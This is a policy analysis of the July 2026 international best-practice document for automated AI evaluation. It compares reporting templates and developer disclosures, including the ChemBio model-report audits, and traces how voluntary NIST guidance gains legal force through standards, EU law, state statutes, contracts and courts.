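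The consensus took up a few hundred words. The best practice document that followed in July 2026 is 20 pages long, and it developed some of the eight areas much more than others:

| Agreed in San Diego | In the July 2026 document |
|---|---|
| Set a clear objective before testing | Three steps for defining what to measure |
| Make methods transparent and repeatable | A list of settings, versions and logs to record, but no report template |
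| Match the set-up to the aim, whether best-case or typical performance | Detailed advice on elicitation |
| Check the quality of results | Advice on bugs, cheating and reading transcripts |
| Strengthen validity and estimate uncertainty | Checks on construct validity, and a request for error bars |
| Describe each evaluation separately in reports | No specific advice |
| Make the main findings clear to non-specialists | No specific advice |
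| Consider different languages and cultures | An opening remark that AI crosses languages |

The last row is surprising because languages were a main subject of the second exercise and a large part of the third, and both produced practical advice on translation and human review. The July document tells evaluators to check automated graders against human judgments, but it does not say that a grader may need a separate check in each language.

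Most of the questions raised in San Diego stayed open. Participants had asked whether evaluations should start from a risk model, a theory of how an ability could lead to real harm. The July document mentions threat models only as one kind of evidence for choosing a benchmark. Participants had also asked what evaluators should do first when money is short, and the document says this "remains an open question". It does not address the disagreement over how flexible report templates should be. Individual members took up the other two questions, what to share and how to test whole systems, in separate posts.

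### The July 2026 best practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote the document for third-party evaluators, organizations that test models for governments and businesses. The network assumes that these evaluators will use existing tests and grade the answers automatically. It started with such tests because it thinks new evaluators will probably run them first.

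The list of exclusions is long. The document does not cover:

- agents, although it says that many of its practices apply to them;
- safeguards, including adversarial attempts to get around them;
- propensities, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- uplift studies;
- assessments that need specialist judges, and open-world evaluations, an emerging method;
- building new tests;
- interpreting results.

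An evaluator could therefore follow every recommendation, report a score of 70% and have no guidance on whether 70% is reassuring. Defining the ability precisely, as the document recommends, can rule out some bad conclusions, but a government would still have to decide for itself what the score means.

The document builds on NIST AI 800-2 and refers readers to it throughout for more detail. The document has no separate section for NIST's last stage, analysis and reporting, and its advice to report uncertainty appears in a list of common problems. NIST's draft is also written for a wider audience than outside testers, and it covers agents.

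In other places the Network goes further than NIST. It says more about elicitation, including the three-way split of test questions described earlier, and its wording is sometimes firmer. NIST asks evaluators to "consider" reporting results for individual questions, while the Network says they "should" keep full logs, including those of any model used for grading.

To keep results comparable, it also says that grading should always be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. By this standard, the pilot's three sets of SQuAD2.0 prompts could all be reasonable, as long as each team said what it was trying to measure.

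The Network refers its readers to passages in NIST's guide, which is still a draft, so NIST could change or remove those passages.

### Questions left to individual members

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the document after a meeting in Seoul and introduced three companion posts. Canada's institute wrote about what evaluators should disclose.

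Singapore's institute addressed how to test a whole AI system, not just the model inside it. It mainly argued that the test should imitate how people use the system. The benefits agency in the earlier example would have to test its search tool, rulebook and website together, because a good model will still give wrong answers if the search tool finds last year's rules.

INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision the test will inform and what result would change it. They can then start with a quick, cheap test and continue only if it finds something. This approach is sensible for a buyer choosing between two chatbots, but riskier for rare dangers, which a quick test can easily miss.

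The EU AI Office had addressed a related question five months earlier, in a journal paper written with the European Commission's research center. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) addresses how evaluations can give useful information about risks without overburdening developers. INESIA was concerned with the evaluator's budget, but the AI Office also has to justify what it asks of companies, because EU law requires regulators to keep their demands in proportion to their aims. The paper treats the right amount of testing as something that scientific methods can help determine.

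### What the agreement amounts to

The July document carries the Network's name and lists the ten members, but it has no signatures, and no member promises to follow it in its own testing. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) presents it as guidance that "aims to help" evaluators. When they announced the document, neither Australia nor the UK named an evaluator that had adopted it. It has no procedure for claiming compliance, so a customer who wanted an evaluator to follow it would have to decide which recommendations to write into the contract.

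China is the most important country missing from the Network. Members can still test Chinese models, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Chinese institutes did not help agree the methods. China seems unlikely to join soon, since NIST says CAISI takes part in the Network partly to "counter authoritarian influence".

There is a good case for starting with a narrow technical agreement. Three well-funded institutes at first got different scores when testing a model on grade-school math, so they were not ready to agree on how dangerous a model was. Technical work is also easier to continue when governments change. The American administration removed "safety" from its institute's name but still hosted the San Diego meeting and contributed much of the content. UK AISI expects the shared guidance to make evaluations easier to compare, which would be useful even if members never agreed on what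 level of risk is acceptable.

The case against the exclusions is that they cover much of what governments most need to know. To judge whether a model is dangerous, governments have to find out whether its safeguards hold, how it tends to behave and how much it helps a novice, and then decide what the results mean. Adan and colleagues, writing about the joint exercises, add that choosing what counts as harm is partly political. Kenya could add fraud tasks to a test, but the scoring followed a framework that others had set. If a document leaves out such choices, each evaluator or its client will still make them.

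The first argument justifies leaving out agents for now. Automated graders disagreed with people on up to 41% of tasks in the third exercise, and UK AISI says agents will get particular attention in the Network's next work on best practice. That argument does not explain why the document says so little about languages, separate reports and plain summaries. Members had already agreed on all three in San Diego, and basic advice on them did not require better science.

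## What evaluators are asked to report, and what a template adds

Suppose two developers test their models on the same 200 coding tasks. Developer A reports that its model solved 62% of the tasks within ten attempts, and Developer B reports that its model solved 55% on the first attempt. Both have documented their method, but anyone who compares only the percentages will probably conclude that Developer A's model is better.

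The figures don't support that conclusion. If the attempts at each task are independent, Model A's first-attempt score could be anywhere from about 9% to 62%. It is lowest if every task is equally hard for the model. In that case, the chance p of success on any one attempt comes from

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.62, so p = 1 − 0.38^(1/10) ≈ 0.092

The first-attempt score is highest if the model always solves 62% of the tasks and never solves the others, because nine more attempts then add nothing. Mixed patterns give scores in between. For example, a model that always solves 40% of the tasks and has a 4.5% chance per attempt on each of the rest would score about 43% on the first attempt and 62% within ten. Model B's first-attempt score of 55% could likewise correspond to anything from 55% to nearly 100% within ten attempts, so either model could be better on both measures.

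To see the problem, a reader has to know how many attempts each model had, whether one success was enough, and whether the model learned after each failure that its answer was wrong. If it did, the attempts were not independent, and A's first-attempt score could be even lower than 9%. With these facts, a reader can tell that the scores are not comparable, but to make them comparable, A would have to publish its first-attempt score or, better, the number of successful attempts at each task. Both figures should already be in its logs.

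### The reporting stage of NIST AI 800-2

NIST AI 800-2 has nine practices, and the last three cover what evaluators do once they have the scores. Practice 3.1 is about statistical analysis, 3.2 is about sharing details and data, and 3.3 is about "qualified claims".

For the first of these, evaluators estimate uncertainty with methods like those described earlier. According to Princeton University's comment on the draft, NIST warns that the analysis may not account for variation from the prompt format or the conditions in which an agent works. A 95% interval for Model A's score would run from about 55% to 68%, but would not cover how the score might have changed with different instructions.

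NIST lists the number of trials per question among the settings that evaluators should document, so a developer that followed the guide would probably mention the ten attempts. Following the advice on sharing data might not reveal much more. Developer A could publish item-level results that mark each of the 200 tasks "solved" or "unsolved" without giving its first-attempt score. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to add average performance across runs and the variation between runs on each task, figures that would reveal the first-attempt score.

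A qualified claim is no broader than the test supports. For example, an evaluator would report that "Model A solved 62% of these 200 coding tasks at least once in ten attempts," not that it "solves 62% of coding tasks." The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to say whether a claim applies to an agent that works alone or to one whose work a person checks. The Box Commons suggested translating statistics into summaries of risk for readers without technical training. For Model A, evaluators could tell customers not to expect a 62% success rate if they let the agent try each task only once.

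### Canada's list of what to disclose

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is the Canadian post in the series that accompanied the Network's July 2026 guide. ISED is Canada's innovation and industry ministry, and its advice applies to every kind of evaluation, including those that people grade. At a minimum, it wants evaluators to disclose:

- the purpose of the evaluation and the uses it applies to;
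- what they measured and how;
- the model or system they tested, with its settings;
- limits on how to interpret the results, including statistical uncertainty;
- any conflicts of interest.

Some of the explanations list exactly what to report. Evaluators should give the formula or code that produces the score, the prompt and version of any language model that grades answers, and the instructions for human graders. They should also describe the questions, including their languages, when they were written, and whether the right answers change over time. ISED's example of a question with a changing answer is who is prime minister of Canada.

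ISED comes close to addressing the problem with Models A and B when it distinguishes a test of a single try from a test in which users ask for the same thing in hundreds of ways. Under ISED, evaluators should describe the conditions of use in enough detail for readers to judge how far a result generalizes. Developer A would have to explain why ten attempts suited its purpose.

It also wants confidence intervals in almost all reports, although its own illustration relies on the overlap rule, which can miss real differences.

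The last item on the list concerns the evaluator rather than the test. A company paid by a developer may do excellent work, but its readers should know about the relationship so they can decide whether they need a second opinion.

ISED expects evaluators to make more use of report templates, but says templates must remain flexible. It cites one from CAISI without describing its fields. ISED's own list sets out principles but doesn't fix where in a report the answers should go, so Developers A and B could both follow it in good faith and still explain their attempts in different terms and in different parts of their reports.

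### Forms with fixed fields

A template can also be too loose to help. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) contains draft NIST forms for describing datasets and models, which the agency plans to submit as a proposal for an ISO/IEC standard. The basic model form has eight fields, and only the one that identifies the model is required. Evaluation is optional. A more detailed default version marks evaluation as "recommended" and suggests that developers report their methods and results, but outside testing and confidence intervals remain optional.

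The basic form is loose because NIST wants it to suit every type of AI model, organization and region. Anyone may write a stricter version, which NIST calls a profile. A profile can make an optional field required or add new fields, but it cannot relax a requirement. A government buyer could write a profile that requires evaluators to report the number of attempts.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is much more specific and covers a narrower subject. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, and provides a three-page template. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The criteria fall into six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, performance, comparison with people or another baseline, and interpretation.

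The interpretation group includes matters that other guidance rarely covers. A developer should say what evidence would have changed its conclusion, how long its staff had to study the results before release, and whether they disagreed about what the results meant. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM rates only the reporting, so a poor test can earn full marks if its developer describes it fully.

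*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, starts earlier, before anyone runs the test. It divides an evaluation into stages and has the evaluator register the goals, design and plan before going further. The evaluator may change the plan later but has to document and justify each change. The process is meant mainly for small and medium-sized teams without an established procedure, and the paper suggests that a client could write it into an evaluation contract.

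Evaluation Cards are an attempt to spare evaluators from filling in forms. For *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers, interviewed people who produce or use evaluations, and built software that collects published results and fills in as many fields as it can. For each score, such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", the software records which version of the benchmark, which subset of its questions and which scoring rule produced the number. It then flags missing settings, thin documentation, results that only one party has reported, and scores that differ between sources. A summary view puts these warnings in plain language for officials, while a research view lists the missing fields.

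The table compares how these documents treat the main items in a report.

| Field | Where it appears | How exactly it is specified |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose or threat | ISED, STREAM | STREAM: the ability, the threat it relates to, and any score that would confirm or rule out concern |
| Model version | ISED, STREAM, NIST's draft forms | STREAM: the exact version. NIST's forms: enough to identify the model |
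| Safeguards | STREAM | Which were active, and how the tester adapted to them |
| Attempts | AI 800-2, STREAM, Evaluation Cards | AI 800-2: a setting to document. STREAM: the number of runs, with a statistic such as the mean or maximum. Evaluation Cards: a named scoring rule, such as pass@1 |
| Temperature and output limit | Evaluation Cards; ISED for temperature | Evaluation Cards: a separate field for each |
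| Grader | ISED, STREAM | ISED: the prompt and version of a grading model. STREAM: also whether anyone compared it with other graders |
| Uncertainty | AI 800-2, ISED, STREAM, NIST's draft forms | ISED: a confidence interval in almost every report. NIST's forms: optional |
| Human comparison | STREAM | Who took part and how they scored, or why a comparison was unsuitable |
| Example question | STREAM, ISED | STREAM: one question with a response. ISED: possibly an invented example, if the real ones are sensitive |
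| Advance plan | PREP-Eval, Evaluation Cards | PREP-Eval: goals, design and plan. Evaluation Cards: a link to the plan |
| Tester's interests | ISED, Evaluation Cards | ISED: any relationship with the developer. Evaluation Cards: developer, outside party or both |

Developer A could enter "62%" in NIST's field for metrics and results, which does not mention attempts. Under STREAM, A would have to state the number of runs and the statistic it used, so readers would learn that 62% counts the best of ten attempts. Evaluation Cards would list A's score under pass@10 and B's under pass@1, as separate measurements. PREP-Eval would help if A had planned to report first attempts and switched after seeing the results.

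Even so, a reader who learns that A used the best of ten attempts can't compare A's score with B's. A template could solve this with a field that requires the first-attempt score whenever a score counts more than one attempt. A could still use ten attempts and put the 62% first.

### What developers leave out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write STREAM, used it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) to score reports on three leading models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these models because their reports were among the most detailed available. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the scores show how much developers disclosed without it, not whether they would have complied with it.

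For most tests, two of the three researchers independently judged whether the report satisfied each criterion fully, partially or not at all. All three then met to settle disagreements and sent their findings to the companies for comment. Because some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, no more than 23 applied to any one test.

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were fully or partially satisfied by at least one test in the reports. No report satisfied the other seven, which include those for an example question, full details of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Individual tests satisfied fewer than 16. The o3 report satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory benchmark but 8 of 22 for another test. The highest counts for any one test were 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini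 2.5 Pro.

The omissions affected how the results looked. The o3 report gave both o3 and its predecessor o1 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. On the harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, the test's makers later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. They published their recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but it could have warned readers that it used the easier format.

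Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took the harder version of the test. Still, a reader deciding whether the model is dangerous would learn far more from a rough human comparison than from knowing that it beat the previous Gemini.

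This is a small study by people with a stake in the standard, and they acknowledge that others might score some items differently. It is also out of date on particular companies, since all three have released many newer models. Its most durable finding is that each developer already published useful details that the others omitted. For instance, Google gave labeled confidence intervals for the virology test, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

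The audit behind Evaluation Cards covers far more results in much less depth. Reuel and colleagues collected nearly 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, grouped them by model, benchmark and scoring rule, and checked each group for the minimum settings another team would need to repeat the test. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of the groups. The limit on answer length was missing in 95.6% and the temperature in 93.9%. For tests of agents, the evaluation plan and the limits on each run were always missing.

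Developers disclosed less than outside testers did. In 180 cases where both had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, outside testers supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers supplied none. Independent checks were also rare, with only one party reporting a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. That threshold doesn't account for chance variation, so some of the gaps may mean little, but half is still a high proportion.

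The benchmarks themselves were thinly documented too. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information in a 28-field form, equivalent to three completed fields. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the software takes most of its benchmark descriptions from a collection of automatically written summaries and found a match for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The count of missing settings may also be too high. The data come from testing software, public leaderboards and contributors, so a temperature that a developer stated only in a long PDF could count as missing, though a buyer comparing ten models would also have to find that PDF.

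### Should a template be compulsory?

Developers decide what to publish about their own models, and they have commercial reasons to publish flattering results. Carro and colleagues compare them to drug companies, which often hid evidence that a drug didn't work or had side effects. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Merck, which obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Most countries now require companies to register a clinical trial's methods and analysis plan in advance.

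A developer can also lose sales by being candid. If A publishes a first-attempt score of 20% next to its 62%, while its rivals publish only their best-of-ten scores, A looks worse for having told readers more. Unlike a voluntary form, a requirement that applies to everyone removes this disadvantage. Reuel and colleagues also note that evaluators have not widely adopted forms they must fill in by hand.

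The main argument for waiting is that the science is young. A form designed for multiple-choice questions would work poorly for an uplift study, which needs fields for participants and control groups. A law could keep such a form in place for years. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches may limit innovation, and McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM a first version that they expect to revise.

This objection applies more to some fields than others. Evaluators will need to state the model version, the number of attempts and the token limit for as long as these affect scores. An evaluator can answer "not applicable" where a field makes no sense. NIST's system of profiles shows how a short common form could have separate extensions for agents, uplift studies and chemical tests, each with its own revision schedule.

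Template fields that require judgment are harder to standardize. STREAM's criterion on evidence that would change a conclusion is valuable, but Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh all their evidence together instead of setting a fixed threshold. They recommend that developers publish an indicative set of results that would raise their risk estimate, and revise that set if they learn more. If a law required an answer in this field now, many companies would probably supply the same vague paragraph each time.

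The burden of documentation is a fair concern for small evaluators and a weaker one for large developers. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that documentation takes time and money and can delay a release, but add that it can save work later. They also report that many organizations, most notably companies, told NIST that standard forms would make documentation easier to write and read. Testing software already records many of the settings, so a program could copy them into the form. A person who understands the evaluation would need to fill in the remaining fields, such as the test's purpose and limits. ISED addresses the burden by expecting more disclosure for riskier systems. The benefits agency in the earlier example could manage with a page, while a developer testing whether a model can help with biological weapons should write much more.

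### Secrets and tiered disclosure

A template can include the fields readers need most without requiring evaluators to publish their questions, which would ruin many tests because developers could train on them. Reed and colleagues argue that outsiders can learn a lot from a single example question, especially about a private test, and that publishing one does little harm. Anthropic's report, for example, described 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" without showing whether they tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. ISED goes further in protecting test questions, advising evaluators to hold back a large proportion of them because developers could use any published ones to generate similar training material.

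Hazardous detail is a more serious problem because even one question might help someone make a weapon, and a full account of successful jailbreaks would show attackers how to carry them out. ISED therefore divides readers into three tiers. The public receives enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and members of the Network, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. The developer may receive full details of the weaknesses so that it can fix them.

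For a chemical weapons test, the public report could give the model version, the number of questions, the number of attempts, the score and its confidence interval. An AI safety institute could receive the questions and prompts. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the outside body then provide a statement for the published report. In their scoring system, a developer that withholds a sensitive detail can still get credit for it if an outsider attests to it. Reed and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for elicitation methods that a company considers commercially valuable.

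Tiered disclosure depends on the outside body having enough staff to check the material and enough independence to report problems. The public also has to trust that body's conclusions. Companies could label too much as sensitive, so each withheld field should include the reason and the name of the body that has seen the contents. For Models A and B, secrecy would be a poor reason to withhold the number of successful attempts, because publishing it would help neither attackers nor developers who want to train on the questions.

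### Gaming and box-ticking

A developer can complete every field honestly and still mislead. If it runs eight benchmarks and reports only the three on which its model did best, the completed forms will not show that the other five were run. Developers may also optimize for whatever the form makes prominent. Corporate Compliance Insights describes a NIST draft that applies Goodhart's law to AI evaluation: when a measure becomes a target, it can stop being a good measure. If buyers looked only at first-attempt scores, developers would have a reason to improve those scores even if other qualities buyers care about got worse.

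Carro and colleagues make the sharpest version of this criticism, arguing that forms completed after a test can "wash questionable practices a posteriori" and create a false sense of quality. Reuel and colleagues, who design such forms, partly agree. They say that their completeness measure does not assess rigor, and they decided against letter grades, pass marks and completeness rankings.

Better template fields can reduce the problem. STREAM's scoring guide distinguishes the minimum from full credit, so a perfunctory answer earns less. A form can also require developers to list every benchmark they ran on the model, including those they left out of the report. Registering an evaluation plan in advance is a stronger safeguard because readers can compare the plan with the results. In the Evaluation Cards audit, however, the field for a link to such a plan was empty for every benchmark.

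A developer can also get around registration because it has unlimited access to its own model. It can run the tests privately, see which results look good, and then register a plan to run those tests again. An outside tester with no earlier access to the model can't do this, but most developers' reports rely largely on their own tests. To check whether the plan came first, a reviewer of those reports would need the dated logs of earlier runs.

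## How voluntary guidance gains legal force

NIST cannot order a developer to report how many attempts it made to get a score, but other bodies can, and they often borrow from NIST. A standards committee can turn a NIST draft into an international standard, and a legislature can reward companies that follow it. A buyer can write it into a contract, and a court can use it to judge whether a company was careful. Some of these routes take a decade, and much of the original detail can be lost.

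### From zero draft to international standard

A zero draft is a complete proposal for a standard that NIST writes with public input and then gives to a standards body. NIST began its zero drafts project in March 2025 because people had repeatedly told it that AI needs standards quickly and that many more kinds of experts should help write them, two goals that are hard to reconcile.

One of the two pilot topics is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST's outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), defines these terms and describes the route to a standard. Verification checks whether a system meets its specifications, while validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. If the benefits agency in the earlier example orders a chatbot that cites a rule in every answer, verification would check for the citations, and validation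 would test whether residents get the help they need.

After public comment, NIST will send the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC. INCITS/AI decides whether to propose the draft to SC 42, whose national members vote on whether to take it up and can then rewrite it. NIST expects to have no more influence at that stage than a typical contributor.

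INCITS/AI can stop a NIST draft at the start. Under ISO and IEC rules, a new project needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and several of them must commit to providing experts. A minority of countries can also stop the draft at the end, because a finished international standard fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. ISO usually estimates that the whole process takes about three years, and it starts only after NIST has finished its own work.

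That work has been slow. NIST released the TEVV outline in July 2025 and took comments until September 12. In March 2026, NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) said staff were still drafting the text. In May, NIST announced an AI Consortium task group for the draft. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said the consortium's activities were expected to resume "in earnest" in August. At the end of July, NIST's project page still offered only the outline. The other pilot topic, documentation of datasets and models, moved faster. Its outline came out two months after the TEVV outline, but ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) called its draft the first document from the pilot. If NIST submitted the TEVV draft in early 2027 and SC 42 took three years, the standard would appear in 2030.

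It would also contain little of the detail in NIST AI 800-2. NIST decided at the outset not to prescribe methods, because it thinks the field is changing too fast, and planned to put current methods in an appendix. Under the outline, evaluators would write fuller reports than other fields need, explaining what they could not measure, how uncertain and how general the results are, and why they made their main choices. But the outline does not list exact figures to report, such as the number of attempts, so this detail is already missing before any committee has voted.

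Amironesei and Dunietz explain that even "shall" in their draft documentation standard sets a condition only for those who claim to conform to it.

SC 42 is developing standards for testing AI without waiting for NIST. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) applies an older series of software testing standards to AI, with testers choosing their methods according to the system's risks. It costs 159 Swiss francs, whereas NIST's guides are free. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft of Part 3, covers verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will cover red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. NIST contributes to the series and intends its own TEVV standard to serve as a framework around it.

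### Where TEVV-Athlon fits

On August 7, 2026, NIST published a second, similarly named document on the same subject. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft, NIST AI 200-2, on which NIST took comments until October 6. The earlier zero draft mainly covers concepts and organizational processes and is meant to become an ISO/IEC standard. TEVV-Athlon is a method for building an individual assessment, and NIST announced no plan to send it to a standards body.

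*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the method's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". The evaluator picks "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. For the benefits agency, one block might be the accuracy of eligibility answers, and the events might be a benchmark test and a trial with residents.

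TEVV-Athlon has no list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, welcomes this because he has seen organizations become good at proving that they completed an assessment without assessing the right risk. He is right about that danger, but the same flexibility makes the framework hard to enforce. A regulator could use it to check that a company went through the four stages, but would need something more to judge whether the company's tests were good enough. If a law gave companies credit for using TEVV-Athlon, they would have a strong reason to turn it into the kind of checklist Marks fears.

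### Presumption of conformity in the European Union

European law gives some standards a legal effect without making them compulsory. The European Commission asks the European standards organizations to write a standard that supports a law. If the Commission accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. As with the EU code of practice, a company that chooses another way to comply has to show that it meets the requirements.

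Article 40 of the AI Act extends this system to high-risk AI systems and to general-purpose models. The Act treats a system that decides who qualifies for public benefits as high-risk and requires it to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which gives a supplier very little guidance. A harmonised standard could specify how to measure accuracy, what data to use and what record of the settings to keep, without making the law itself more detailed. This route has the best chance of any of making detailed testing rules matter across a whole market.

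The process is also slow, and a draft standard can be rejected or challenged at many points. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, for a set of AI standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. National standards bodies can vote a draft down, the Commission can decline to publish the reference, and a member state or the European Parliament can object formally.

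An ISO/IEC standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC may adopt one, but they may need to change it first, because ISO's management standards deal largely with risks to an organization's objectives, while the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For a NIST zero draft to create the presumption, it would have to pass through INCITS/AI, SC 42, the European organizations and the Commission. NIST would have no vote in the European organizations or the Commission.

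### State laws that reward use of a framework

American states can give voluntary guidance legal force faster by naming a NIST document in a statute. Ohio did this for cybersecurity in 2018, when it gave companies a defense against some data breach lawsuits if their security programs reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as NIST's. For AI, states usually name NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023 that divides risk management into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks.

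The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as inciting people to harm themselves. Only the state attorney general can enforce it. A company is not liable for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it "substantially complies" with the generative AI profile of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or with another recognized framework. This condition applies only to internal reviews. A company that discovers the violation through red teaming or a user complaint has a defense without showing that it followed NIST's guidance.

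As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI Act required more. It covered discrimination by AI systems in important decisions such as hiring and lending. To use the defense, a company had to discover and cure the violation and also comply with NIST's framework, the ISO/IEC 42001 management standard or an equivalent, so red teaming alone was not enough. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026 and kept reworking the act, so a company should confirm that the defense is still in force before relying on it.

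Colorado's governor signed the act only 16 months after NIST published the framework, and Texas credited the generative AI profile within a year of its release. But a legislature can withdraw the credit as easily as it gave it. NIST can also change what a Texas defendant has to show without any vote in Texas, because the Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile.

The statute incorporates the whole framework, but the framework contains little detail on evaluation. It recommends documenting test sets, metrics and tools, and recording the limits on how far results generalize, but not reporting the number of attempts or the token limit. NIST does not certify compliance, so the attorney general and the courts would have to decide what "substantially" means. The frontier AI laws of California and New York instead require large developers to describe how they apply standards.

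### Contracts

A purchaser can make a NIST guideline binding by writing it into contracts, as the Defense Department did in cybersecurity. In 2015, NIST published SP 800-171, a guide to protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. The Defense Department put it into a standard contract clause and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to carry out its 110 requirements. The voluntary guide became a condition of doing defense work, and no legislature had to vote on the requirements.

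Checking compliance took much longer. Contractors at first scored themselves on a scale from −203 to 110. One of them, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 in 2021. A consultant told the company in 2022 that its true score was −142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle claims that it had defrauded the government. In November 2025, ten years after NIST published the guide, the department began phasing in a new system with outside assessments for many contractors.

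AI purchasing is at an earlier stage. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies that buy language models to obtain certain documents from the sellers, including cards that describe the model, system or data. It did not prescribe a fixed set of evaluation fields.

A single buyer can be much more precise. The benefits agency could require bidders to report the first-attempt score, the number of attempts, the token limit and the exact model version, and to let the agency inspect the logs. It could do this in its next contract, within months, and keep all of the detail. But one state agency has less bargaining power than the federal government, and a large developer may be more willing to refuse its special terms. A clause also protects only the parties to that contract, so the next agency has to negotiate its own.

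Private companies can also make voluntary guidance effectively mandatory if enough of them act together. The big payment card networks require shops that accept their cards to follow a common security standard, and shops that refuse risk losing the ability to take cards. Insurers could similarly cover an AI product only if its evaluation report meets a named guide. The card networks and insurers decide what their contracts require, and they can drop a requirement that loses them business.

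### Reasonable care in court

A court can give weight to guidance that no law or contract mentions. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Common industry practice is evidence of what was reasonable, but it is not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

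Government guidance can play a similar part. In 2009, thieves used stolen passwords to take about $588,000 from the bank account of Patco, a construction company in Maine. The bank's software flagged the payments as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank acted on the warning. The legal test was whether the bank's security was "commercially reasonable", which is related to reasonable care but not identical to it. A lower court ruled for the bank, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2012 after comparing the bank's security with federal regulators' guidance and with what other banks did.

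Suppose an AI developer claimed that its agent was safe to work alone, and the agent then caused a loss. The plaintiff's lawyer could point to the advice in NIST's AI 800-2 on debugging, or on claiming no more than a test supports, and ask why the developer ignored it. The lawyer needs no one's permission to cite a guideline, although a judge may exclude it or a jury may give it little weight. The developer could reply that AI 800-2 was a draft and only asked evaluators to "consider" many of its practices, and such soft wording weakens a guideline in court as well as in ordinary use.

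Lawyers need only one relevant sentence from a guide, so a specific recommendation can reach a court unchanged even if the rest of the guide is ignored. But a court acts only after someone has suffered a loss, and a ruling can take years, as it did for Patco. Many cases settle before a judge addresses the standard of care. A developer deciding what to put in next month's report therefore faces a real but vague threat of a lawsuit.

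### Whether standards work

All of these routes assume that a company that follows the guidance will do better than one that does not, but there is very little evidence on whether that is true. In a contractor report for NIST, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) found little research on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and most of it was descriptive. For emerging technologies such as AI, the literature is "even more scarce or nonexistent". One reason is that people often treat publishing a standard as the goal.

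Lane proposes evaluating standards the way economists evaluate social programs. Researchers would write down how a standard should lead to its intended results, collect data at each step, and compare the outcome with what would have happened without the standard. The comparison is the hardest part. Suppose companies adopt a testing standard and their chatbots' error rate falls from 10% to 6% in a year. If the rate at similar companies without the standard falls from 10% to 7%, because everyone's models improved, the standard accounts for only 1 point of the 4-point fall.

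Even that estimate could be wrong, because companies choose whether to adopt a voluntary standard. The careful ones may adopt it first and would have improved faster anyway. Lane suggests comparing changes over time in groups that differ only because of some outside factor. Differences in state law probably won't provide such groups. Texas rewards use of a framework and many states do not, but a company that sells the same model everywhere will probably follow the same practices everywhere.

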